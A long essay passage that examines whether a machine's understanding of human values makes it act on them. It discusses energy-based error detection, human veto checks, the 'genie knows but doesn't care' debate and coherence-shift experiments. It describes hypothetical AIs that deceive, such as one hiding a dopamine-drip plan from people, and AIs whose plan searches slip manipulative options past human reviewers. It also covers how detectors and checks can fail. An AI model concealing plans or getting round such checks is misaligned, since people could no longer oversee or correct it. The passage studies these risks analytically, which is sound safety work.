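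| True kind of state | States tested | Recognized correctly | Labeled "prototype" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 3,000 | 95.6% | 2,869 |
| Stored example | 300,000 | 74.1% | 77,582 |
| Spurious state | 438,361 | 99.2% | 3,683 |

The classifier missed few prototypes, but only 3.4% of the states it labeled as prototypes really were. Most of the false ones were stored examples, which are unstable in these networks, so a settled network would never be in one. Without those, 44% of the prototype labels were right. The classifier mislabeled fewer than 1% of spurious states as prototypes, but spurious states outnumbered prototypes 146 to 1.

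The label's reliability therefore depends on how often the network settles wrongly. If a network reached a prototype half the time and the same error rates applied, the label would be right about 99% of the time.

The test works less well where a designer would need it most. In networks with more prototypes, the prototypes' energies looked more like those of spurious states, and classifiers trained on networks with 10 prototypes did noticeably worse on networks with 20. In networks that stored unrelated patterns, stored and spurious states also became very similar near capacity. All the classifiers performed poorly when they had to handle both kinds of network at once.

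### Why a good fit proves little

Some errors can't be detected from the margins. If every unit in a stored pattern changes sign, every net input changes sign too, so the margins stay the same. A pattern that an attacker has planted also has margins like those of any other stored pattern.

The energy and the margins both come from the weights, so they measure how well a state fits what the network has stored. The margins can reveal a bad blend of good patterns, but not a bad pattern that is stored accurately, because that pattern fits perfectly.

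The total energy is an even poorer guide, because above a load of about 0.05 a spurious state can have the lowest energy. Outside evidence can also make the stability ratio misleading. Suppose an input of size b pushes every unit of the hospital machine toward the dangerous blend. On a scale where the weights hold each unit of a safe plan with a strength of 1, the blend's ratio rises to (0.5 + b)/(1.5 + b) and a safe plan's falls to (1 − b)/(1 + b). Once b exceeds about 0.37, the blend looks more evenly held than the safe plan. An inspector can avoid this by leaving the input out of the calculation, but that means ignoring the evidence about the situation.

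### Does the input look familiar?

Deep networks have a similar signal, which engineers use to detect inputs unlike the training data. A classifier gives each possible label a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Networks often give one label a very high probability even when the input is unlike anything in the training data, so a low top probability is an unreliable warning sign.

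Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the logits directly. They treat each label as a state whose energy is minus its logit, and combine them into one number for the input:

E = −log(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + …)

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the logits. Inputs with high energy count as unfamiliar. Two logits of 10 and 0 give the same probabilities as 5 and −5, but the energies are about −10 and −5. The probabilities keep only the differences between logits, while the energy also reflects their overall level.

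In one of the paper's examples, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave its top label a probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, which belonged to none of its categories. The energies of the two images were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, with cutoffs set to accept 95% of familiar images, a test based on the top probability accepted an average of 51% of the unfamiliar ones, and a test based on energy accepted 33%. Further training to raise the energy of a large collection of outside images reduced the energy test's average to 3.3%.

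Without that extra training, nothing guarantees that familiar inputs have low energy. As *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) notes, adding the same constant to all the logits changes the energy but not the probabilities. The usual training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't fix the energy's overall level. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some labels also get higher logits than others whatever the input, so it subtracts each label's average logit before computing the energy.

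Recent tests suggest that the energy works best when the input is very strange. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025), it ranked an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one about 90% of the time on the dataset that differed most from the training data, and did much worse when the difference was smaller. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found that the best way to combine the logits varies between networks. According to *CORE* (2026), scores of this sort can't detect an unfamiliar input that happens to produce confident logits.

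Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment will fix this. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate the two. If an airplane has some of the features that mark a dog, the network may confidently classify it as a dog, because training never required it to learn what makes airplanes different from both.

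They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A detector measured how far the network's internal features were from those seen in training. It ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar image only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For larger networks, they trained a detector on both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage a real detector wouldn't have, and on the hard datasets it still couldn't fully separate the two. They conclude that larger models, ensembles of models and training on outside images don't remove the basic problem. These measures can still improve scores on particular tests, as the 3.3% figure shows.

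For a machine with a goal, errors that resemble familiar cases are more worrying than obviously strange ones. The machine might detect a harmful plan that differs from everything it has learned, but it would not detect one that resembles ordinary kindness in every respect it has learned to measure.

### Confident and calibrated

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that when it is 90% confident, it is right 90% of the time. A calibrated model could ask for help whenever its confidence was low. But calibration is an average over some set of situations, and it may not hold in others. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still lists overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs among the main obstacles to detecting them.

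The colored digits from the last section show how both signals can fail together. A network that classified digits by color and always reported 85% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on the training images but right on only 10% of the test images. A detector of unfamiliar inputs wouldn't help much either, because every combination of digit and color in the test also occurs in training. Only the proportions have changed, so no single image looks strange.

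Agreement between models isn't a well-calibrated signal either, as the mistakes of Kohli's unanimous judges showed.

### Asking people first

An objection from a person is a better signal in one respect, because it doesn't come from the machine's own weights. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore proposes "checking code" that steps in at any hint of a mismatch between the machine's plan and what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called a similar proposal "an extremely good idea", but warned that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check its plans with people would rewire their brains without first checking that plan with them.

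In the comments, he described the procedure in more detail:

1. The machine asks itself whether a plan gives people choices or forces something on them.
2. If the plan involves force, the machine predicts how people will react and canvasses a sample of them.
3. At the first hint of an objection, it reviews the plan seriously and asks everyone.
4. If anyone objects, it doesn't force the plan on them. If even experts can't understand the plan, people can refuse it for that reason alone.

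This would stop the dopamine drip in the usual version of the story, because the people in it scream their objections. The difficulties arise in the steps before anyone can object.

Jessicat's first objection was that step 1 relies on the machine's own concept of force. If that concept matches the human one in ordinary cases but not in some rare ones, the machine will skip the check in exactly those rare cases. Loosemore answered by repeating the claim about linked and converging concepts, so the check provides no independent protection if that claim is false.

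Another commenter asked how the machine would decide when to consult anyone. It can't ask before every half-degree turn of a robot arm, and always acting without asking could be disastrous. It would therefore have to judge each case by its context, the approach Loosemore favored. He compared the knowledge this takes to a massive book on which actions are significant enough to raise with people first. The commenter feared that making this judgment reliably was as hard as building a safe machine. In the hospital example, the state that leaves out the overnight check would also affect whether the plan seems important enough to mention.

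Jessicat's second objection was that a powerful search for plans people approve of will find manipulative ones. Loosemore again replied that a swarm relaxation system wouldn't contain such a strong constraint.

But Loosemore's own veto is a strong constraint. If one person's objection can end a plan, that rule outweighs everything else in the system. If it were only one weak constraint among thousands, the others could outweigh it and nobody would have a veto. Loosemore would do better to accept the veto as an exception. A rule that can only block plans is much less dangerous than one that chooses them, because when it blocks a plan by mistake, the machine doesn't act.

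Leaving out the search rule doesn't remove the problem, either. Suppose people overlook the flaw in a harmful plan 1% of the time, and the machine replaces each plan they reject with another. If it submits a hundred harmful plans and people's errors are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one gets through. The plans that survive are the ones whose flaws people can't see, even though no part of the machine is trying to deceive anyone. In step 2, the machine also predicts people's reactions, so predicted approval can shape its plans before anyone hears of them. Loosemore could fairly answer that a machine with his design would rarely think of harmful plans. In that case, though, the weak constraints would be preventing most of the harm, and the check would add less.

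Consent can also shift gradually. One commenter suggested that a clever enough machine could steer people into wanting something like the drip. Loosemore replied that the checking code would make the machine ask for consent to the steering itself, and that people would refuse. The commenter then imagined people consenting to slightly tastier food, then to something a little more pleasurable, and so on. The checking code would prevent this only if the machine recognized the series of offers as one plan.

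A strict veto also blocks too much. If one person in a million objected to a harmless plan affecting eight billion people, there would be 8,000 objections. Another commenter also found the rule too simple, asking whether a police robot should release a criminal who objects to being arrested, or a medical robot should skip a vaccination because a child dislikes needles. Exempting only those who object, as Loosemore's wording suggests, would work for some plans but not for the arrest or the vaccination. The machine would then have to decide whose objections count, so its interpretation would matter again.

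### Restarts, second opinions and abstaining

Letting the network settle several times from different starting states is an extra check that takes little compute. In a large network that stores three random patterns and receives no outside input, about 65% of random starts lead to a stored pattern or its inverse, and about 35% lead to a mixture. Each pattern turns up in about 11% of runs and each mixture in about 4%, so a hundred restarts would give a useful hint about whether a given state is a stored pattern or a mixture.

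But random restarts discard the evidence about the current situation. If each run keeps that evidence, many runs may agree because they began in the same basin. Since every run uses the same weights, a wrong stored pattern will also come back as often as a right one.

A separately trained system has different weights if it learned from different material. Under Hebb's rule, two networks that store the same patterns have identical weights, so the second would add nothing. Even with different training, shared errors limit the benefit of a second system. Suppose each of two systems misses 10% of harmful plans. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 1%. With a correlation of 0.56, the average Hossain and colleagues found among three leading models, both would miss about 6%. The second system would still catch about two in five of the harmful plans the first missed.

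These checks help only if the machine is allowed to stop when they disagree. One version of Hopfield's network has this ability built in, since it goes into a neutral state when no memory matches its input. Loosemore's safe mode for a well-designed robot is a similar idea.

A stricter cutoff for when to stop reduces one kind of error but increases another. With the cutoff that Liu and colleagues used, a machine handling 10,000 ordinary requests a day would needlessly refer about 500 of them to people, and without the extra training it would still accept a third of the unfamiliar ones. A stricter cutoff would catch more unfamiliar requests but send people more false alarms, which they might learn to approve without looking.

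Stopping can also do harm, for instance if a patient needs treatment at once. Designers could require more agreement before irreversible actions than before easily reversible ones, but the machine would then have to distinguish between them. One commenter gave the example of Mickey Mouse, who enchants a broomstick to carry water and discovers only afterwards that he can't make it stop.

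## Does understanding a goal make a system pursue it?

Mickey's broomstick doesn't understand what Mickey wants. A very intelligent machine presumably would, but Loosemore's critics at MIRI argue that this alone wouldn't help. In their view, a machine could interpret its instructions exactly as people meant them, understand every objection to what it was doing, and still carry on, because understanding doesn't determine what it does.

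### From smiling faces to genies

The argument grew out of the dispute over smiley faces. In 2001 Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more powerful machines as their basic values. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) wrote that he saw machines as an opportunity because people have to accept the competitive motives they evolved with but can design the motives of machines.

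Yudkowsky's galaxy of smiley faces was an objection to this plan. He called it a technical failure, in which the code does what its programmers wrote but not what they think it does. In a 2011 passage that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky answered that people who find the story absurd, as Hibbard did, are imagining a ghost in the machine, an agent that looks over its own code and overrides it when the results seem wrong. He added that better recognition wouldn't rescue the plan. A machine that recognized faces well enough to exclude every tiny face and every doll would still fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed.

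In an earlier story, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device with no intelligence that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the owner sets the pump to favor outcomes in which she is far from the building's center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the owner forbids explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. These failures aren't misunderstandings, because the pump doesn't understand anything. Yudkowsky concludes that a genie is safe only if it shares all of the wisher's standards of judgment.

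Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, turned the genie into an explicit model of a superintelligence. Their "Golem Genie" has the power to reshape reality, but it is literal and recognizes only precisely specified rules and values. This literalness could mean that the genie can't grasp an imprecise wish, or that it grasps the wish but can act only on the precise part. Loosemore took it as a statement of his Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. But Muehlhauser and Helm discuss programming a machine to *want* what people want before it grows beyond their control, which suggests that they saw the problem as at least partly one of motivation.

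Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, removed the ambiguity in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", which was partly an answer to Loosemore. He mainly argues that programmers have to write the objective for a simple early version of the machine, the "seed", before it understands human values and while their own understanding is poor. Their mistakes still affect what the machine does long after it understands those values better than they do. They can't just tell the seed to adopt good values once it is clever enough, because they would first have to specify in code what counts as good values.

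### The argument, stated exactly

Without the genies, the argument is short:

1. A system with an objective chooses the action that it expects to score best on that objective.
2. Its knowledge affects the choice through its predictions of what each action will lead to.
3. Learning what its makers really meant improves those predictions, but it leaves the scoring as it was.
4. So the makers' real wishes affect the choice only if the objective already gives them weight, or if they change what an action would lead to.

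In symbols, the system picks the action a that maximizes

Σ P(o | a, K) U(o)

where the sum runs over possible outcomes o, K is everything the system knows, P is the probability of an outcome given the action and that knowledge, and U is the objective. New facts enter K, and nothing in the formula carries them into U.

A commenter on *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* imagined programmers who define benevolence by a formula, B001, and program a machine to maximize it. The machine works out that they would have preferred a different formula, B002. The commenter asked why a machine programmed to maximize B001 would switch to B002.

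Suppose the machine expects a B001 score of 100 from the dopamine drip and 60 from leaving people alone. It then learns that people hate the drip. If their hatred doesn't lower B001, the scores stay at 100 and 60. If the machine expects people to pull out the tubes, the drip's score might fall to 40, but a drip installed in secret could still score 100. In that case, understanding people better mainly leads the machine to hide its plan from them.

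Another reader asked whether a drive to seek truth would make the machine care about real benevolence. The drive would give the machine a reason to find out what benevolence is, but not necessarily a reason to care about it. A historian can want to know exactly what a conqueror believed without adopting those beliefs.

This is also a different argument from the one Loosemore attacked. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reader's comment on his essay, points out that Yudkowsky expects the machine to listen to the protests, understand them and update its beliefs without changing its behaviour, and that he doesn't expect it to be certain it is right.

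The argument is valid for a machine built this way. It doesn't show how likely the objective is to be wrong, or that a powerful machine has to keep its objective separate from its knowledge.

### One set of constraints for thought and motive

Loosemore conceded in the comments that certain kinds of planner would behave as his critics described. He answered that the division between a goal and the knowledge about it exists only in the logical design. In a swarm relaxation system, motives come from the same kind of distributed constraints as thoughts, so there is no separate B001 that knowledge can't reach.

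He also thought his critics were inconsistent. They accept that a machine will revise a subgoal when the evidence shows it has gone wrong, but they exempt the top goal from revision. He would remove the top goal's special status and use many contextual constraints to keep every goal from drifting.

The critics have a reason for exempting a top goal. A machine drops a subgoal because the subgoal no longer serves some further goal, and a top goal has no further goal to serve. In a system without a top goal, a motive can still go wrong by failing to fit the other constraints. The system would then correct the motive towards whatever those constraints favor, which is good only if most of them already favor what people want.

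One commenter framed the disagreement as a question of whether the same software both understands human values and carries out plans. If it does, it is hard to see where the risk comes from, but if separate software does each job, the plans can depart from the values the system understands. Another commenter thought that each side had assumed a different architecture and found its assumption too obvious to mention.

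*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes an example from MIRI's 2017 technical agenda that is awkward for Loosemore. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but they haven't concluded that contraceptives are abhorrent. Human beings are his only working examples of swarm relaxation, and they understand the process that made them without adopting its purpose. He could reply that people were never taught to share that purpose, whereas engineers would raise a machine with their own purpose in mind. That reply is fair, but it relies on the machine's upbringing, rather than its architecture, to produce the right motives.

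### Three beliefs and an action

We can use the energy function to test whether a system will pursue a goal it understands just because its thoughts and motives share one set of constraints. Take a network with three belief units and one action unit. Each belief unit is at plus when the network correctly represents one fact. The three facts are that people refuse the drip, that they would be miserable on it, and that the programmers meant something else by happiness. The action unit installs the drip at plus and leaves people alone at minus.

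Each pair of belief units is joined by a link of weight +1, and each belief unit receives evidence of size 1 for the truth. The action unit receives a constant input of d in favor of installing the drip, perhaps because training rewarded anything that raised a measure of pleasure. A link of weight −c joins each belief unit to the action unit, so each correct belief counts against installing the drip. When all three beliefs are correct, the action unit's net input is d − 3c, and the network installs the drip if d is greater than 3c.

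| State | c = 0.2, d = 1 | c = 0.5, d = 1 | c = 1.5, d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs right, leaves people alone | −5.6 | **−6.5** | −4.5 |
| Beliefs right, installs the drip | **−6.4** | −5.5 | −7.5 |
| Beliefs wrong, leaves people alone | +1.6 | +2.5 | +10.5 |
| Beliefs wrong, installs the drip | −1.6 | −2.5 | **−10.5** |

The table gives the energy of each state, with the lowest in each column in bold. It leaves out states in which the belief units disagree, since none has the lowest energy.

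With the weakest links, the network's best state by its own measure is to represent all three facts correctly and install the drip anyway. The network has no separate goal module, and relaxation cannot remove the conflict between the facts and the action. The links penalise this conflict, but the push towards the drip outweighs the penalty.

Better evidence doesn't change this. If the evidence for each fact rises from 1 to 100, the energy of both states with correct beliefs falls by 297, and the gap between them stays at 0.8. This is the critics' argument in terms of energy, since the added evidence makes the network's beliefs about what people want more certain without changing its choice.

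Stronger links change the choice, as the middle column shows, and so do more links. With links of 0.2, six facts would oppose the drip with a total of 1.2 and stop it. A thousand facts with links of only 0.002 would oppose it with a total of 2. This is the best case for Loosemore, since a system that connects a large amount of knowledge to every action needs only a weak link from each piece.

But having a single energy function doesn't determine how strong those links are. Under Hebb's rule, the link between a fact and an action depends on how often the two occurred together in the stored examples. If a network learned what people want by reading, but learned how to act from rewards that didn't depend on what it had read, the links could be close to zero. Training can also weaken an existing link, as it did in the language models that worked out the right answer to a mathematics problem and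 then chose option A.

In the last column, the links and the push towards the drip are both strong, and the network gets all three facts wrong in its lowest-energy state. Because the links are symmetric, the action unit also affects the beliefs, and installing the drip fits better with the belief that nobody objects. If the network already has the facts right, ordinary relaxation would preserve them, because each belief unit still has a net input of +1.5, but slow annealing would lead to the false beliefs. Putting motives and beliefs into one system can therefore bring them into agreement by making the beliefs false.

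### What language models did to the argument

By 2023 people could test the old examples on a real system. Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 should change minds at MIRI, and he separated two problems that the slogan about the genie combines. The first is obtaining an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and the second is making a machine care about maximizing that function. He said that MIRI had presented both as hard, and that GPT-4 showed the first to be easier than expected.

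He argued that anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer, whereas a machine that merely understands values might lie about them or stay silent. In principle, engineers could use those answers as the objective that earlier writers had despaired of writing down. He didn't claim that MIRI had expected machines to be unable to understand people, or that GPT-4 cares about human values.

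The record partly supports him. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the broomstick in *Fantasia*, which floods the room because Mickey's instruction left out most of what he cared about, and called the story "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Soares also named two critical pieces of work in that talk, designing a process that learns values and connecting it properly to the part of the machine that acts. Yudkowsky replied "Well said" when someone told him in 2010 that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

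On the other hand, MIRI had not ruled out what later happened. In its technical agenda, it argued that nobody can write down a rule that identifies pictures of cats, but a system can learn to identify them from examples, and perhaps machines could learn human intentions in the same way.

The people who wrote the warnings mostly answered that Barnett had the emphasis wrong. Soares recalled people saying that of course a machine could read Wikipedia, watch some humans and work out what they value, and that the hard part was making it care. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected such good language skills so early, and said this had led them to update some of their models of AI. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, saying that the essay is about how much information human values contain, which matters for what a superintelligence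 must be made to want, and was never about what a superintelligence could understand. One reviewer of Barnett's essay found it implausible to deny that Yudkowsky's story was a parable about AI.

A weakness of Barnett's proposal is that a function that judges outcomes as well as an ordinary person does will still make mistakes, and a powerful search tends to find the plans that it mistakenly overrates. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgment, and he argues that Yudkowsky's essay asked only for the judgments a person would actually make. He may therefore not be changing the original standard, but that doesn't make the search any safer. GPT-4's answers are good evidence that a machine can judge plans people give it, but much weaker evidence that it can safely search for the plans it rates highest.

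A year later, Barnett regretted some careless wording and restated his claim in terms of behaviour. He wrote that language models usually do what the user meant, so they don't fit the old picture of a machine that rigidly follows a flawed goal to its extreme. This claim is stronger because it concerns action as well as understanding. The usual reply is that the warnings were about machines powerful enough to gain by defying people, and that the models of 2023 could hardly pursue a long-term goal at all. Good conduct from a weak system is consistent with both views, but it should count somewhat against anyone who expected machines at every level of ability to take instructions too literally.

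The dispute remained open in 2025 and 2026. One reviewer, Seth Herd, judged that the discussion under Barnett's essay had "essentially failed to make progress" on perhaps the most important question in the field, which is why some people think alignment is very difficult and others think it is fairly easy. In January 2025 a user of LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, was still asking whether the problem of the hidden complexity of wishes had been solved. Essays linking to the two older pieces kept appearing, including *Giving AIs safe motivations* in August 2025 and *Constitutional AI Alignment* in May 2026. Barnett and his critics at MIRI agree that a powerful machine would understand what people mean, but they disagree about how much evidence the good behaviour of existing models provides about the motives of much stronger ones.

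### The part of the claim that survives

Loosemore's nanny is an AI that tries to make people happy but misunderstands what happiness is. His argument that many soft constraints would prevent this kind of mistake still holds to the extent that it survives the problems of shared errors, spurious states and shortcuts. Language models lend it some support, because they learned what people usually mean from many soft regularities in text, without anyone having to write the meaning down.

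A nanny that understands the objection and replies "I don't care" has a fault in its motives. Weak constraints stop such a nanny only if the links from what it understands to what it does outweigh all opposing influences, including in situations that never came up in training. Loosemore's design allows such links and may even make them likely, since it doesn't isolate the motives from the rest of the system, but relaxation alone doesn't create them.

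Language models weaken Bensinger's point about timing. His seed AI received its objective before it understood anything, whereas developers first train a language model on text, from which it learns what people mean, and then train its behaviour. They can therefore try to make it pursue a goal it already understands. If they succeed, better understanding also improves its behaviour. If the training instead makes it pursue something similar, such as people's approval, it could understand the difference perfectly and still pursue approval.

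## What does human reasoning show about minds built this way?

Loosemore's only working examples of swarm relaxation are people, who generally understand what others want and act on it. In 2014 he counted "approximately seven billion" of them and no logical AIs that work at or near the human level.

Many everyday examples support this argument. People fill in most of what an instruction leaves out, and they rarely interpret one in an absurdly literal way. A babysitter told to keep the children quiet doesn't sedate them, even without a complete list of forbidden methods.

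If human minds work by relaxation, then a mind of that kind can have common sense. Loosemore's argument also requires that the common sense come from the weak constraints, and that it survive in a machine nobody can overrule.

### Weighing explanations

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Thagard proposed a theory of explanatory coherence, which treats the choice between rival explanations as a problem of soft constraints. His program, ECHO, has a unit for each hypothesis and each piece of evidence. Positive links join a hypothesis to the evidence it explains, and negative links join it to its rivals. The links work in both directions. Evidence also gets input from a unit that is always on, which favors observations, but the network can still reject them.

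Activations run from −1 (rejected) to 1 (accepted). On each cycle a unit loses a small fraction d of its activation a, called the decay, and its net input h pushes it up or down. If h is positive,

new a = a(1 − d) + h(1 − a)

The unit stops changing when a = h/(h + d). Negative input gives the same result with the sign reversed.

*Coherence*, a textbook chapter, describes a simpler version based on later work by Thagard and Verbeurgt. The task is to accept or reject each proposition so that the satisfied links have the greatest total weight. A positive link is satisfied if its two propositions are both accepted or both rejected, and a negative link is satisfied if one is accepted and the other rejected. If accepted is +1 and rejected is −1, the satisfied weight equals (W − E)/2, where W is the sum of the weights' absolute values and E is Hopfield's energy without outside input. The most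 coherent set of beliefs is therefore the state with the lowest energy.

Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, used ECHO to simulate a 1979 experiment by Lord and colleagues. People with strong views on the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one that it doesn't. The experimenters varied which method went with which result. Participants found the study they agreed with more convincing and better conducted, and reading both studies made their views more extreme.

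In the simulation of a supporter, every unit starts at 0.01 except the always-on unit, which feeds the existing attitude. The unit for "the favorable study is convincing" ends at 0.28, and its counterpart for the unfavorable study ends at −0.28. The unit above the favorable-study unit settles at 0.50, and the link between them has a weight of 0.04, so the favorable-study unit receives 0.02. With a decay of 0.05, a common setting for these models, the formula gives 0.02/0.07, or about 0.29, which is close to the simulated value and doesn't depend on the study's quality.

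### Quest against Smith

The death penalty experiment involved people who had already made up their minds. *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (Holyoak and Simon, 1999) studied people who started without a firm view. It used an invented legal case in which a software company, Quest, sues an investor, Jack Smith, for libel. Smith had posted a negative message about Quest online, and Quest's share price then plummeted and the company went bankrupt. The two sides disagree on six points, including whether the message was well founded, whether Smith acted out of spite, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

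Students first read short descriptions that didn't mention the case and rated similar arguments in them from −5 to 5. Then they read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. Of the 48 students in the main analysis, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. Despite this nearly even split, 75% rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

Holyoak and Simon combined the ratings into a score that is positive when it favors Quest. Before reading the case, the students who later sided with Quest averaged 0.37 and the others −0.20. Afterwards, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56. Both groups had at first mildly agreed with both the newspaper and the telephone comparison, but afterwards each group favored the comparison that helped its verdict and rejected the other.

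This change is called a coherence shift. Half of these students also rated the arguments before giving a verdict, while they were supposedly waiting for another judge to rule on a related case. Their ratings had already shifted, and didn't shift further after the verdict. So the students weren't just changing their ratings to justify a verdict they had already given.

The students may have privately decided by that point. In *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) therefore gave some students no reason to decide. They told one group only to memorize the arguments. Others expected to hear more about the case later, or to explain it to another student. The table shows the gap between the average scores of students who eventually supported Quest and those who eventually supported Smith.

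| What students expected to do | Students analyzed | Gap before reading | Gap after reading, before verdict | Gap after verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the case | 47 | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Memorize it | 120 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Judge it, hear more or explain it | 157 | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

In the last experiment, the shift was about the same size whichever of the three tasks students expected. Another 25 students rated the arguments twice without reading the case, and their ratings showed no such shift. Trying to understand the case was apparently enough to cause it. If Loosemore's machine worked the same way, its view of the evidence could be slanted before it had a plan for anyone to check.

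### How a warning disappears

Holyoak and Simon reproduced the shift with a variant of ECHO. Their simulated judge starts with very weak opinions, all weighted 0.01 except a dislike of internet regulation, which is weighted 0.02. Reading the case adds links of 0.10 between each argument and the verdict it supports. After 50 cycles the verdict for Smith has an activation of 0.92, and the network has accepted all of Smith's arguments and rejected all of Quest's. Updates are partly random, so other runs end with the opposite verdict and the opposite view of every argument.

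*The dynamics of bidirectional thought* derives coherence shifts mathematically from a bidirectional associative memory (BAM), a relative of the Hopfield network. In a BAM, two layers of units excite and inhibit each other. A much smaller example can show how coherence shifts affect warnings.

Suppose six considerations bear on a plan, four for it and two against. Each consideration is a unit with its own evidence of size 0.5, and a link of weight 1 connects it to a unit that represents the plan.

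1. The plan unit updates first. Its net input is 4 − 2 = 2, so it turns on.
2. Each of the two warnings now gets +1 from the plan and −0.5 from its own evidence, so it flips.
3. All six considerations now favor the plan, and its support has risen from 2 to 6.

An objection of size 3 would have stopped the plan if it had arrived at the start, but it has no effect if it arrives after the network has settled. Anyone who inspected the settled network would find six considerations in favor of the plan and none against it.

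This is a serious problem for Loosemore, because a bad plan can distort the knowledge he relies on to stop it, as it could in the last section's drip network. The designer can't simply remove this feedback, because it also lets a reader recognize a smudged letter from the word around it. Simon and Read call the process an "equal-opportunity distorter" because it changes whatever prevents coherence, whether or not the change is reasonable.

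In an old study, Esch asked participants how Bob would react if he thought Jim was stupid, then discovered that Jim had written some poems Bob loved. 46% expected Bob to think better of Jim, and 29% expected him to think worse of the poems. Both reactions would make Bob's beliefs consistent, but only the first is a sensible response to the evidence.

Strong evidence is harder to explain away. In the example above, a warning backed by evidence of more than 1 would survive. Simon and Read likewise say that firmly held beliefs shift less than weak or ambivalent ones. Billions of people screaming on dopamine drips would presumably be strong evidence, but one programmer's polite doubt might not be.

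People also don't notice the shift. In a further experiment, Holyoak and Simon asked students to recall their original ratings about half an hour after giving them. The students' final ratings predicted what they recalled better than their original ratings did. According to Simon and Read, a later study found the same problem even when participants were paid for accurate recall. A person can therefore sincerely say that the other side never had much of a case. A machine could do better, because it could store its first assessment of each warning and compare it with the final one.

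### How good is the evidence?

The before-and-after comparison is weakened because many of the first ratings concerned other companies and other investors, so some of the change may be a reasonable response to the facts about Quest and Smith. The questions about free speech and about the newspaper and telephone comparisons are less affected, because they concerned the internet in general both times.

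Holyoak and Simon's third experiment tested the direction of influence more directly. They told 32 students that Smith had a history of honest criticism and another 32 that he had a history of harming and libeling companies. Quest won the verdict of 28% of the first group and 78% of the second. The second group also became more favorable to Quest on whether the message was false, whether it had caused the collapse and whether Smith had broken a company rule.

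It is fairly reasonable to trust a known libeler less on questions of fact. Holyoak and Simon tested that explanation with three statistical models, all of which fitted the data worse than their own model. But on the two cleaner points, free speech and the choice of comparison, the groups' views after the verdict did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Simon and Read's review nevertheless lists free speech among the opinions that Smith's history changed.

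The same students then judged a dispute about staff bonuses at another internet company, where the newspaper and telephone comparisons came up again. Smith's history had a small but significant effect on whether they credited that company's profits to its employees or to its new computers, but no significant effect on their verdicts. Loosemore wants distant knowledge to bear on every plan, and this experiment suggests that distant but irrelevant information can then influence reasoning too.

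The basic shift has held up well. It appeared in all six of these experiments, though they all used versions of one case and students at one university. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* found similar shifts in another complex legal case, even when the researchers changed the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof. When people changed their minds about the verdict, their view of the facts changed to match, though the 1999 experiment had only six such people and three of them didn't show this. Simon and Read report that laboratories in several countries have found coherence shifts, in tasks from financial auditing to gambling. But both helped develop the theory, and they say they take the wider research on biases as given.

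In *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning*, Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff (2025) expect strong beliefs to change how people interpret new evidence while hardly changing themselves, but they note that most studies measure only one of these effects. They describe an experiment by Engel and Glöckner in which people assigned the role of prosecutor or defense counsel interpreted the same evidence to suit their role. Oeberst and colleagues predict that clear contrary evidence would remove an effect like this, but they knew of no study that had tested it. This is probably the most important missing experiment for Loosemore's argument.

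None of this proves that human minds are swarm relaxation systems. Holyoak and Simon say their simulation shows only that such a network *can* produce the pattern, and they didn't try to reproduce their students' exact ratings. They also accept that some human reasoning runs in one direction. For example, rain implies a wet lawn, but in southern California a wet lawn usually means sprinklers.

Psychiatric researchers have used similar networks to model delusions. In 1987 Ralph Hoffman compared the fixed false beliefs of some people with schizophrenia to the unintended stable states of an overloaded Hopfield network. Edmund Rolls and colleagues later proposed nearly the opposite, that weakened connections make the basins too shallow to keep a thought stable. These simulations show that a network can produce something like a delusion, but they don't show that patients' delusions arise this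 way. They are much weaker evidence than the experiments on students.

### What else keeps people sensible?

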